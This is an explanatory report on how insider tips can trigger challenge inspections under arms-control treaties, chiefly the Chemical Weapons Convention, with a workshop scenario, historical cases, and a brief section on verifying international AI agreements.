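# Insider tips as triggers for short-notice inspections under arms-control treaties

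## What an insider tip must do to start an inspection

Arms-control treaties limit or ban weapons, and many let their members check one another's compliance. In this process, called verification, a government, or an inspectorate acting for many governments, gathers information about another state's forces and factories and judges whether they fit the treaty. A few treaties also let inspectors enter, at short notice, a place that the state never declared. Inspectors need a reason to go there, and sometimes that reason is an insider tip, a report of a suspected violation from someone with inside knowledge, such as an employee, contractor, official or defector.

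### Routine and triggered inspections

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), verification should detect violations early enough for the other side to respond, deter them by making cheating costly and risky, and build confidence that the treaty is working. No treaty is "100% verifiable", according to the report, and the judgement that a state has complied is ultimately political.

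Most of the raw information comes from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals interception. A state runs these from outside the other's territory and would do so with or without a treaty. During the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union relied on them almost entirely. In the late 1980s their treaties began to include on-site inspections, which, unlike satellites, depend on the inspected side having agreed to them.

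Most of these visits are routine. A state declares its bases or plants, and inspectors check whether the declaration is true. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in February 2011, the United States carried out 16 inspections and Russia 17 in the first eleven months. Routine visits can come at short notice. The original START treaty of 1991, for example, allowed random, short-notice checks on the number of warheads a missile carried, and these required no suspicion of a violation.

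An inspection outside the routine schedule needs a trigger, meaning an event or evidence that entitles someone to start it. The two most relevant kinds here are challenge inspections and special inspections. In a challenge inspection, one treaty member demands a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the main treaty that allows this, though no state has yet requested one. A special inspection is an extra visit that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, may request when its information is not enough to verify a state's nuclear declarations.

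The case for triggered inspections is that a state that wants to cheat will do it away from the declared sites if inspectors watch those sites well. *Verification Challenges* (Acton, 2011) made this point about a future ban on nuclear weapons. A government could leave some warheads off its declaration and hide them, since warheads are small, easy to move and easy to shield. Small uranium enrichment plants are also extremely hard to find. Satellites are poor at finding such targets, but a person who works at a hidden site knows where it is. Acton also noted that inspections are only as useful as the information that guides them, and insiders are most useful for telling inspectors where to look.

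### From tip to finding

A tip passes through several people or organizations before it gets inspectors into a site, and it can fail at any stage. A fictional scenario in Tucker (2002), *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, shows how. It concerns Chamberlain, a state-owned chemical complex in a country called Erehwon. In May 2002, Jonathan Tucker of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought together 28 experts from eight countries, who used the scenario to talk through a challenge inspection from start to finish.

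The tip first has to reach someone who can act on it. A worker at Chamberlain tells a visiting American pediatrician that a plant there is making "gas warfare agents". She goes home and telephones the State Department. She can describe the man but never learned his name, so nobody can ask him anything further. If he had met no foreigner, or if she had thought it none of her business, the tip would not have reached the State Department. Some inspectorates can also take a tip directly. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary (2022) has a category for "third party information", which covers information that states, organisations or individuals may volunteer about another state.

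Analysts next assess the tip by looking for corroboration, which is independent evidence that supports it. The American government has infrared images of unusual activity at night and an intercepted telephone call in which two plant managers argue about shortages of chemicals, including a nerve agent ingredient, for a Ministry of Defense order. Neither proves much alone, since Chamberlain makes agricultural chemicals and a night shift may only mean a large order, but together they support the worker's story. Analysts may drop a true tip because they find no second source, or believe a false one because they don't know that the second source got its story from the first.

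Then a government, the requesting state, has to turn its suspicion into a formal request to inspect the territory of another, the inspected state. In the scenario, the US president makes this decision, and he could as easily have decided that the request was not worth a quarrel with Erehwon. The workshop's participants also assumed that anything shown to the treaty's council would reach its members' capitals and probably leak, and they doubted that a government would willingly expose its intelligence sources. Their doubt fits the scenario, where the inspectors' written mandate mentions a report by an American citizen and some photographs but not the intercept, the only item that pointed to a nerve-agent ingredient. A tip may therefore have to supply more of the evidence before the council than it did in private.

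The request must now pass a screening step, usually a vote. Erehwon's allies on the council have a few hours to stop the inspection, but they lack the votes. They might have enough under a different voting rule, as the next part explains.

The tip loses most of its value when the inspectors try to gain access. The request arrives on a Monday morning, but the inspectors do not get inside the fence until dawn the following Sunday. By then the authorities have told all the workers to stay at home, including everyone who might have confirmed the tip and presumably the man who gave it. In the research laboratory, the escorts let the inspectors into five of fifteen rooms, chosen at random, and all five are empty. The escorts refuse access to what looks like a high-security area. They also refuse samples from drums of apparent chemical waste and offer water from the treatment plant instead.

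The last step is the finding. The inspectors have detected no banned chemical but have some unresolved ambiguities. Erehwon's deputy foreign minister calls the request frivolous and demands expenses, lost profits and punitive damages. The scenario never settles whether the worker was right, which is realistic, because a bad inspection leaves everybody free to believe what they believed before. An inspection can also help an innocent state, but only if the inspectors see enough. The Arms Control Association quotes Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's work in Iraq, as saying that inspection gives the inspected party a chance to show that it is complying.

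### Four design choices

Treaties differ in how they set up this path, and four choices account for most of the difference.

A tip must first reach someone who can request an inspection. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, only member governments can do so. For special inspections, the request comes from the IAEA itself. An insider can't start either kind of inspection, so the tip needs a sponsor, and sponsors have other interests. A government may keep quiet to protect a trade deal or a source, while an inspectorate has to keep working with the state it accuses. *Who Watches* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counted 99 compliance mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements and found that only 13 were challenge verifications. International bodies ran nine of those 13, but only about a fifth of all the mechanisms. In treaties between two states, the parties nearly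 always inspect each other.

A tip may also have to meet an evidence threshold, a rule on how strong the evidence must be before an inspection may start. The chemical treaty calls for "all appropriate information" from the requesting state but sets no standard of proof. Tucker's participants concluded that without a clear threshold, the decision would depend on politics. But a threshold close to proof would require evidence that only the inspection could supply.

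The third choice, who can stop the inspection, depends on whether the council votes to approve inspections or to block them. In the scenario's council of 41 states, if approval needs a simple majority, the requesting side must find 21 votes in favour, so an abstaining or absent government helps the accused. If approval needs consensus, that usually means only that nobody formally objects, so absence does not stop a request, but a single objection does. If the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members vote to block it, as under the chemical treaty, opponents need 31 votes. The inspection then survives as long as 11 states back it, abstain or fail to turn up, so an abstaining or absent government helps the accuser.

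The last factor is how soon inspectors can enter the site after giving notice. They may land half a day after the inspected state learns of the request and then wait days at an airport or a perimeter fence. How much the delay matters depends on what the tip described, since a reactor will still be there in a week but papers, drums and members of staff may be gone.

Fast entry leaves less time for corroboration, and a government that must win an approval vote will have to show more of its evidence to more people. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) combines six such variables, including how deep inspectors can go and whether a state can delay or reject a visit, into a score from 0 to 100 for each of 31 agreements. START scored highest, at 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no negotiated verification protocol, scored 18.82. Wan and colleagues chose the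 weights themselves during a short research sprint, so the decimals mean little. The more useful finding is that treaties with many members tend to have weaker verification than US–Soviet ones, even where the weapons are as dangerous, because the two superpowers had equal incentive and ability to demand strict checks from each other.

### What access gives away

Even governments with no violations to hide have reason to resist inspections, because inspectors who come to look for one thing also see others. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit arms. Monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating risky without revealing so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage. If no level of monitoring does both, no deal is possible.

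Their model makes the trade-off exact. In each period a state that arms in secret succeeds with probability λ, and its success is then obvious to all. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side spots the attempt with probability τ. Cheating therefore comes to light in a given period with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). With some invented numbers, let λ be 0.1. If satellites and spies alone give a τ of 0.2, the chance is 0.28; if inspectors raise τ to 0.7, it is 0.73. In simplified notation, a deal holds when

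δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two sides save by having the deal, G is what the cheat gains by becoming newly armed rather than being punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. Admitting inspectors raises τ, which helps, but it can also shrink S, because what they learn reduces what the side that sent them would lose in a war or spend on an arms race.

Like a spy, an insider tip raises τ without opening sites to inspectors. This avoids the trade-off in the model, which assumes that the watching side can miss cheating but never sees cheating that isn't there. Real tips can be mistaken or malicious, so governments usually want inspectors to check them, which brings the trade-off back.

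Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence fits the argument well. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general arms limit would have required because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which the powers could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

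The usual compromise is managed access, in which inspectors enter on negotiated terms that let the inspected side shield secrets unrelated to the treaty. The five empty rooms at Chamberlain were an example. The chemical treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), allows the host to cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of buildings or rooms. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has shielded is innocent. Tucker's participants noted that managed access offers inspectors few if any benefits and that heavy use of it makes them suspicious.

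### Why AI raises the question

Several recent proposals would also use insider tips to help verify agreements on artificial intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would protect people who report concealed chips, undeclared data centres or prohibited training, and would allow challenge inspections based on "credible information". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists whistleblower programmes with guarantees of asylum among the measures governments could have ready within a year.

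Unlike most sites that arms inspectors know, many of the data centres and laboratories in question belong to private companies, and their secrets are commercial as well as military. Forbidden work may also look just like permitted work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) treats this as a general difficulty of arms control, since almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and computing is an acute case. A hall of chips training a model that a treaty bans looks much like one training a model that it allows, whether seen from inside or by satellite. National technical means could probably find a large data centre but would have far more trouble establishing what it was computing, which an engineer on the project would know.

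Confidential information is also harder to shield at a data centre than at a chemical plant. The inspected state can log off a plant's computers and still leave the drums and pipes to be sampled, but at a data centre the computers are the evidence. *Trust but Quantify* therefore expects reporting duties and triggered checks to carry over to AI more easily than deep access to systems and training data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would confine inspections to the largest clusters of chips, and suggests that inspectors might only examine randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring devices. That would protect trade secrets well but do little to test an insider's claim about what a particular team had trained the month before.

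*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that the inspected side might retaliate against a whistleblower or block or alter their messages. Its remedies include having employees visit the verifying body, all for the same length of time so that nobody stands out, though it says this may be impractical for a company with some 100,000 staff. It also suggests that both sides agree in advance on what a protected report may contain. The report could give a high-level description of the suspected violation and pointers for investigators, but no copies of models, data or code unless some confidentiality-preserving technology handles them. An engineer who kept to those limits would have no files to back up the report.

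## The chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspection: how a request works

Once a member government requests a challenge inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention regulates what follows almost hour by hour. The convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its members run it through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The relevant OPCW bodies are the Executive Council, made up of 41 governments, and the Technical Secretariat, made up of officials and inspectors under a Director-General. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the evidence on how one would go comes from trial inspections and the expert workshop of 2002.

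### From "any time, any place" to a timetable

In 1984 George Bush, then US vice president, took a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Its main provision was a right to inspect "any time, any place", which the other side could not refuse. According to Smithson's *Still Rudderless*, the proposal shocked other governments. The United States and the Soviet Union had not yet agreed even to routine inspections of each other's missile sites, which began in mid-1988.

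By August 1991, President Bush's negotiators were asking for looser rules. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that France and Canada led the opposition, with support from most developed countries, while China and most developing countries wanted even looser rules. Elisa Harris of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, objected that the United States was losing its chance to see suspect sites in developing countries. Governments were also trying out inspections on their own territory. Canada and the Netherlands sent the conference a report on a joint trial in January 1991. The report appears in a United Nations list of conference documents.

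The final text kept "any place", which in theory includes a private house, and kept the rule that a state cannot refuse an inspection. It greatly weakened "any time", since the inspected state can keep inspectors outside for days, and it lets that state negotiate over what they see inside.

### What the request must contain

Article IX of the convention gives the right to a challenge inspection, and Part X of its Verification Annex sets out the procedure. Both are on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, on the pages *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, respectively.

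Article IX starts with milder steps than an inspection. A government that suspects another state of breaking the treaty can ask it for an explanation, directly or through the Executive Council, and that state has ten days to reply. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the government can call for a special session of all member states. States "should" try to settle matters this way whenever possible, but *Challenge Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Huang 1998), a paper by the OPCW's director of external relations, makes clear that they may skip these steps.

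The experts at Tucker's workshop thought many countries would take a request without private talks beforehand as a "slap in the face", but that asking for an explanation would warn a violator, who could then remove the evidence. They favored consultation for minor doubts and going straight to inspection for serious ones, such as suspected weapons production. Asking first is even riskier when the suspicion rests on an insider tip, because a question precise enough to need a real answer may also reveal the source to the accused state.

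If the government goes ahead, it must specify in its request the state to be inspected, the point of entry (the airport or port where the inspectors will arrive), the size and type of the site, and the observer it wants to send. It must also say which provisions the other state may have broken, describe the nature and circumstances of the possible violation, and supply "all appropriate information on the basis of which the concern has arisen". It can give the exact location later, as long as the Director-General has it in time to tell the inspected state 12 hours before the team arrives.

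The treaty does not define "appropriate", and it bars "unfounded" requests without saying what makes a request well founded. Tucker's participants took the words to mean that a request needs enough detail to justify an investigation but can fall far short of conclusive proof, and that the requesting state need not reveal its sources. On that reading, one worker's account could be enough.

The Director-General must send the request to the inspected state, so the accused government reads whatever the requesting state has written in it. This makes it harder to protect the worker who supplied the tip. A detailed request is more persuasive to the council but also more useful to the security service looking for the source.

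### Screening: a check of form and a blocking vote

The Director-General has one hour to acknowledge the request and must then check that it contains the required items. Huang called this task purely technical. The Director-General does not assess whether the suspicion is well founded, and may help the requesting state correct a faulty form. Tucker's participants expected a slightly fuller review to check that the supporting information met the treaty's minimum. However, the treaty never defines that minimum, so a tip with little supporting information would probably pass.

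The Executive Council receives the request at the same time and has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty, and only if three-quarters of all its members, 31 of 41, vote to stop it. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part in the decision, but the threshold stays at 31. If both have seats on the council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them vote against stopping it, abstain or stay away.

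Some delegates might miss the council meeting unintentionally. According to the workshop, many worked from Brussels rather than The Hague and might not receive instructions from their capitals in time. If the council never meets, the inspection still goes ahead. The participants thought a successful block was extremely unlikely but not impossible.

Weak evidence is not one of the three grounds for a block. Opponents could call a thin request frivolous, but they would have only half a day to persuade 31 governments, possibly before anyone on the council knew which site the request concerned. The blocking vote therefore guards against harassment but does little to screen out requests with weak evidence. The pressure to bring good evidence is political, because a government that accuses another in front of 40 others wants them to believe it. The participants suggested that such a government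 should share its information privately with key allies first and rely as far as possible on open sources such as press reports, a category that rarely includes insider tips.

### The clock

Most of the deadlines run from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry. The table compares the limits for an undeclared site with the times in the workshop's scenario, a request to inspect the Chamberlain chemical complex in Erehwon.

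| Step | Treaty limit | Chamberlain |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the inspected state | At least 12 hours before arrival | 13 hours |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter | Within 36 hours of arrival | 33 hours |
| Inspectors get inside | Within 108 hours of arrival | 108 hours |
| Length of the inspection | Up to 84 hours, unless both sides agree on more | 84 hours |

An inspected state that uses all its time has at least 120 hours between formal notice and the first inspector entering the site. The US Defense Department regarded the 108 hours as an absolute right, which was somewhat controversial. The participants expected the warning to be longer in practice, because a council member would probably tell the accused government about the request. They advised the requesting state to withhold the name of the site, but admitted that a real violator would know where to start cleaning up.

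The inspected state has less time when the site is a declared plant. It must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours, and at most of these plants inspectors get access after a briefing of no more than three hours. A tip about a hidden workshop inside a declared factory could therefore get inspectors through the gate in little more than a day. The slower timetable applies to undeclared sites, where an insider's knowledge is hardest to replace.

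Much of the waiting time is spent settling the perimeter. The requesting state draws a line around the area it wants inspected, at least ten metres outside any building. If the inspected state objects, it has 24 hours to propose another line, which must enclose the whole of the original. It may want a larger area to keep inspectors away from sensitive buildings in the early stages, or to have more places to hide things. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the inspected state's line becomes final. Huang described the inspectors' line as prevailing, but this contradicts Part X. The inspected state must give access within the original line in any case, so the delay does not reduce the area open to inspection.

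Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the inspected state must begin recording vehicles that leave the site, to stop evidence leaving in the meantime. The OPCW considered this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility", according to the workshop. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over the monitoring. They may film the exits, search departing trucks under managed access, and sample air, soil and waste water in a 50-metre band outside the perimeter. They may not search people or private cars, so they could catch a truckload of nerve agent but miss a laboratory notebook in somebody's bag. In one trial at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles drove out at once during a change of shift, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and on trucks carrying drums.

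### Managed access, the report and the charge for abuse

Once inside, the inspectors negotiate access building by building. The inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional rules on property and searches. In the United States, the government needs a warrant if the owner objects. The state may shield what it needs to for national security, but not to conceal a violation. The inspectors should start with the least intrusive method that will do the job. The state can cover equipment, limit inspectors to randomly chosen rooms, and restrict sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector to part of a site.

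Britain tested how far this could go in trial inspections at government facilities, mainly to find ways of protecting secrets. John Walker of the Foreign Office told the workshop that no building had proved too sensitive to allow inspectors some access, provided the site prepared carefully. He advised inspected states to build credibility by being as open as possible wherever they had no specific security concern, and to find out the answer to a question rather than guess. Hosts who seemed too helpful made the inspectors suspect they were being led. He said inspectors should look for anomalies, follow paper trails, seek evidence for whatever the host told them, and not let the use of equipment dominate the mission.

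These lessons are good evidence that a state that complies with the treaty can admit inspectors without revealing its secrets, but weaker evidence that inspectors can catch a cheating state, because nobody was hiding a violation at the British sites. The trials various countries ran also used teams of about ten inspectors, and a large industrial site might need several times as many.

The inspection team must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. The inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection's end and can ask the Secretariat to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, though the Secretariat may refuse. The final report is due within 30 days of the inspection's end and goes to every member. It contains the facts found and an assessment of how much access and cooperation the inspectors received, including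 any denial of access.

The Executive Council then has to consider whether a violation occurred, whether the request was within the treaty's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right. If it finds a violation, it can demand a remedy within a set time or take grave cases to the United Nations. If it finds abuse, it must examine whether the requesting state should pay any of the inspection's costs. According to Tucker's participants, a finding that a request was frivolous or abusive would need a two-thirds majority. The treaty does not specify whether an honest mistake counts as abuse, which matters to a government acting on a tip it cannot fully check.

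### Chamberlain: using the tip

Thomas Cataldo, a US Defense Department official, wrote the workshop's scenario, in which an intercepted call and infrared images back up the worker's claim that the paediatrician passed on.

The tip gave inspectors a good reason to go to Chamberlain but little idea of where to look. The site covers some 700 acres and has about 50 structures, and the worker did not say which he meant. The participants warned of a "needle in the haystack" problem when inspectors lack intelligence about particular buildings. Records might have narrowed the search. The team was supposed to include people who could audit documents, and the workshop's examples of useful ones included overtime sheets and purchase orders. At Chamberlain, the overtime sheets could show who had worked after production normally stopped at 7 p.m., and the purchase orders could show whether the plant had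 been buying the nerve agent ingredient that the two managers argued about. The site's waste-treatment plant, which ran around the clock, was another possible innocent explanation for the night-time images.

But the inspectors could check for that ingredient only if somebody had told them about the telephone call, which the American request left out. The workshop's solution was to have the observer, whom the requesting state sends along with the team, give the team leader the details in confidence. The written request could then stay vague, and the final report would leave the details out so that governments would go on supplying them. For an insider tip this is probably the most valuable provision in the procedure, since it gets the details to the inspectors without putting them in a document that the accused government will read.

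The inspected state can cut this channel, however. It may refuse the observer, in which case the report will record the refusal. In the scenario, officials instead drive the American observer to the airport hotel in a separate car and give him a room on the fifth floor, while the inspectors sleep on the third. An elevator operator with a government badge keeps them from visiting each other. The participants thought such tactics could backfire. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer had orders to collect intelligence, and the hosts confined him to a small room. He called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information.

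### The first hours

The OPCW had no aircraft of its own and had found commercial flights quickest and cheapest. In the scenario, the 30 inspectors could not all get seats on one plane, so four arrived at 5 p.m. on Tuesday 2 July and the other 26 followed the next day on three flights with the equipment. Erehwon refused to let the first four leave for the site until everyone had landed and its officials had examined all the equipment. The examination ended at 9 p.m. on Wednesday, and the team reached the perimeter at 2 a.m. on Thursday after a five-hour drive.

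Erehwon broke no rule in doing this. The participants pointed out that a state that wanted to look cooperative could let the advance team start watching the gates immediately, but that the treaty did not require it to. The inspectors then spent three more days outside the fence, monitoring the gates. The participants recommended that the advance team always have one more person than it needs to watch every entrance. This precaution would cost little, but it works only if the inspected state lets the team travel.

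### Inside the fence

The 84 hours began at 5 a.m. on Sunday 7 July and ran continuously. The participants expected the team to need four to six hours to unpack and calibrate its laboratory. They also passed on the Secretariat's estimate that inspectors could realistically collect and analyse at most seven samples on site during a whole inspection: two from soil or surfaces, two or three of liquids, and one or two of waste water. The complex had about 50 structures. With so few samples, inspectors need to know in advance where to take them, and they could learn that from a good tip.

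Analysis takes so long that the team should collect samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends if it wants results before leaving. In the scenario, the inspectors asked to sample the drums of apparent chemical waste on Wednesday 10 July, the last day. Even if Erehwon had agreed, the team would probably have needed an extension or an outside laboratory.

The inspected state can also insist on "blinding" software, which hides part of each result to protect trade secrets. At the strictest setting, the analyst learns only whether the sample contains a chemical on the treaty's most restricted list, not which one or whether the machine is working properly. The software does not report chemicals outside the treaty's lists, so a plant making a new agent could pass. The participants preferred to run the full analysis with officials of the inspected state in the room.

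They also criticised the way the inspectors handled the research laboratory, where Erehwon let them into five of fifteen rooms, chosen by lot. Random choice works well for identical storage bunkers. If eight of fifteen bunkers held weapons, a random five would include at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time. But forbidden work in a laboratory may occupy a single room, which a random five would include only one time in three. Several participants argued that the inspectors should first have walked through the whole building with the doors open and then picked five rooms themselves. If the worker had named a room, they could then have chosen it, whereas a random draw might have missed it.

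The other way to test the tip was to question witnesses. The scenario's mandate required inspectors to interview staff about any chemical weapons work, and the participants thought that people might be more forthcoming in an informal talk than in a formal interview. But Erehwon had sent the workers home, which left only the site's manager. Language would have been a difficulty in any case. At a trial inspection in Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three quarters of what they heard.

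The participants did not expect even a well-run inspection to find filled munitions. A violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of the building that held them, because refusing access does less political damage than getting caught. Inspectors could realistically hope for no more than a "whiff of cordite", a set of anomalies and unexplained refusals. The requesting state should therefore say from the start that it wants to clarify a concern, and should not let anyone treat a lack of proof as proof of innocence.

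The workshop identified two ways an inspection can end without an answer. The mandate can be too vague for the inspectors to work with, or the two sides can fail to resolve a dispute over access. Both happened at Chamberlain, where the mandate was vague partly to protect sources. When Erehwon then called the request frivolous and demanded compensation, the United States' best defense would have been to show that its suspicion was genuine. Its strongest evidence was the intercepted call, but using it would have revealed that the Americans were listening to Erehwon's telephones.

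## Why no state has requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have repeatedly accused one another of serious violations since it took effect in 1997, but none has requested a challenge inspection. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), this was still true in July 2025. By then, no member had requested an investigation of alleged use either, the treaty's procedure for determining whether someone has used a chemical weapon. No request for either had become public by late November 2026. A secret request is unlikely, because it would have gone to the Executive Council and probably leaked.

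In October 2025, the OPCW Director-General told the council that the Secretariat cannot start any investigation itself, although allegations of chemical weapons use were growing (OPCW, 2025).

### Iran: an accusation without a request

In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of continuing to make chemical weapons and of holding several thousand tons of agent. Both countries belonged to the convention, so the United States could have requested an inspection, but it never did. Jonathan Tucker, who ran the 2002 workshop, suggested that it may have been reluctant to disclose the intelligence behind its assessment. This was well-informed conjecture. Greengarden repeats the suggestion in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an article he wrote as a law student at Georgetown University.

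Washington kept its evidence secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any of it came from an insider or pointed to a particular site. A request has to name a place, and a government can be confident that a stockpile exists without knowing where it is. If the United States had that problem, an insider's tip about one warehouse would have been more useful than a better estimate of the stockpile's size.

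Iran would probably have disputed the procedure as well. According to Greengarden, China, Iran and Russia have argued that a government must exhaust every form of consultation before it requests an inspection. The European Union replied that the treaty's negotiators had deliberately softened the consultation requirement from "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible". The European reading fits the final wording much better, but a dispute over procedure would still have let Iran's friends shift the discussion away from Iran.

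### Salisbury and Navalny: evidence from the victims

In March 2018, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, in the English city of Salisbury. The attack later led to the death of a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. Britain blamed Russia, and Britain and its allies expelled Russian diplomats. Britain also asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit, in which OPCW staff collect or check samples at the invitation of the state where the poisoning happened.

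To request a challenge inspection over the Salisbury poisoning, Britain would have had to choose a site in Russia. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Novichok programme, publicly revealed the programme in the early 1990s. His account was good evidence that Russian scientists knew how to make such agents, but it was a quarter of a century old and could not show where the Salisbury batch had been prepared. An assassin needs very little nerve agent, and a laboratory could probably make that much in one room and clean up within the five days that the treaty's timetable allows.

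The poisonings of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny brought governments closer to a challenge inspection. After he survived a Novichok attack in August 2020, governments sent Russia formal questions under Article IX's consultation rules, according to HSToday. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024, and his family took biological samples out of the country. The FCDO's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026), issued on 14 February, announced that analysis of samples from Navalny had confirmed the presence of epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs that does not occur naturally in Russia.

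The samples served a similar purpose to an insider tip, since no satellite could have collected them. They do not quite amount to one, because Navalny's family were not employees or officials with knowledge of a weapons programme. They were also evidence of a poisoning and did not show where the poison was made. According to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, it was unclear whether the five governments had anything beyond the laboratory results, such as intelligence about a secret production programme.

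The clearest lead to a specific site was public. According to The Insider's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту, в которой отвергает обвинения*, a Russian-language news report, staff of a Russian state chemistry institute published a method for making epibatidine in 2013. The institute had already come up in investigations of the Novichok agents, and the European Union and the United States have sanctioned it. A government could name the institute in a request, but a published method is weak evidence of a violation, and inspectors arriving years later might well find an ordinary laboratory.

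On 5 March 2026 the five governments took the milder step of asking the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from Russia. Russia replied on 13 March, within the ten days allowed, and France wrote to the council again on 4 May, as the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records. Russia rejected the accusation and argued that toxins belong under the separate treaty on biological weapons. According to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the Director-General considers epibatidine to fall under the chemical convention. That view would help a requesting state, because the council can block a request that is clearly beyond the treaty's scope.

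FDD (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Russia, urged the five to go further by requesting a technical assistance visit and pushing for an OPCW investigation inside Russia. It noted that members had so far made statements, kept Russia out of a leadership post on the council and asked for clarification.

### Syria: the site at Barzah

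On 7 April 2018 a Syrian government helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a residential building in Douma, near Damascus, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites, 76 of them at the Barzah research centre outside the capital. Greengarden argues that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection of Barzah instead. His argument starts with Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International, who asked why the Americans did not use their intelligence to request an inspection if it was good enough to aim missiles at these buildings.

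Inspectors had already visited Barzah under a November 2016 Executive Council decision that ordered inspections there twice a year. Syria learned on 19 January 2017 that the first team would come ten days later, postponed the visit on security grounds and admitted the inspectors on 25 February, but they did not see every area. They returned in November and again found no listed chemicals in their samples and no suspicious activity. Greengarden attributes this to Syria having had more than five weeks to clean up before the first visit. A challenge inspection would have cut the notice to days, added an American observer and put monitors at the exits.

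He is right about the notice. His other points are weaker:

- Even on the treaty's timetable, Syria could have moved chlorine cylinders before anyone was watching the exits.
- The 2016 decision already promised "unfettered access" to every room, which is more than managed access would have given. Syria's failure to honour it suggests that a new mandate might have fared no better.
- Factories may legally hold chlorine, which becomes a chemical weapon only if somebody intends to use it as one. Finding cylinders at Barzah would have left the question of intent, and settling that would probably have taken documents or a witness.

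The American intelligence on Barzah remains secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included an insider tip. The only insiders who spoke publicly were scientists from the centre, who told CBS News after the strike that they made medicines and that the American claim was "totally incorrect". Their denial is weak evidence, since employees of Assad's government could hardly have said anything else on camera.

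The three governments also wanted to punish the Douma attack and discourage another, which an inspection could not do. The OPCW investigated the attack through its Fact-Finding Mission, which it had set up in 2014 to look into reports of toxic chemicals in Syria. An investigation of alleged use normally starts when the victim state asks for one, which a government that gasses its own people won't do, but the mission did not need a request from Syria. The team left for Syria on 12 April but couldn't enter Douma for almost a week after arriving because of explosives, hostile crowds and other dangers. It eventually concluded that the attackers had used a chemical containing reactive chlorine.

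Since Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors have begun to learn how much they missed. In January 2026 a senior UN disarmament official told the Security Council that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 Syria had declared may have played a part in its chemical weapons programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Inspectors had visited 23 sites by then, with access that the new government described as unrestricted, and at least two locations appeared to be ones Syria should have declared. In October 2026 the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* reported that 42 munitions left over from the programme had been destroyed that August. Some of the sites that no state challenged may therefore have been good targets for inspection, but inspectors gained access to them only after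 the government changed.

### Ukraine: proof of use, a dispute over the user

Ukraine says Russian troops drop riot control agents, such as tear gas, on its positions. Police may use these chemicals, but the convention bans them as a method of warfare. Germany (2026) told the council in March that the reports of three technical assistance visits had confirmed the chemicals were used and left "no reasonable doubt" that Russia was responsible. The visits established only which chemicals were present.

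In July 2025, Kyiv asked for an investigative mechanism rather than a challenge inspection. The OPCW has kept testing samples for Ukraine since then, and confirmed a toxic substance in some from the Dnipropetrovsk region, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*. Ukraine published its national investigation in November 2026, and the Secretariat confirmed that the method met its standards. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain was still asking other members to support having the OPCW independently identify those responsible.

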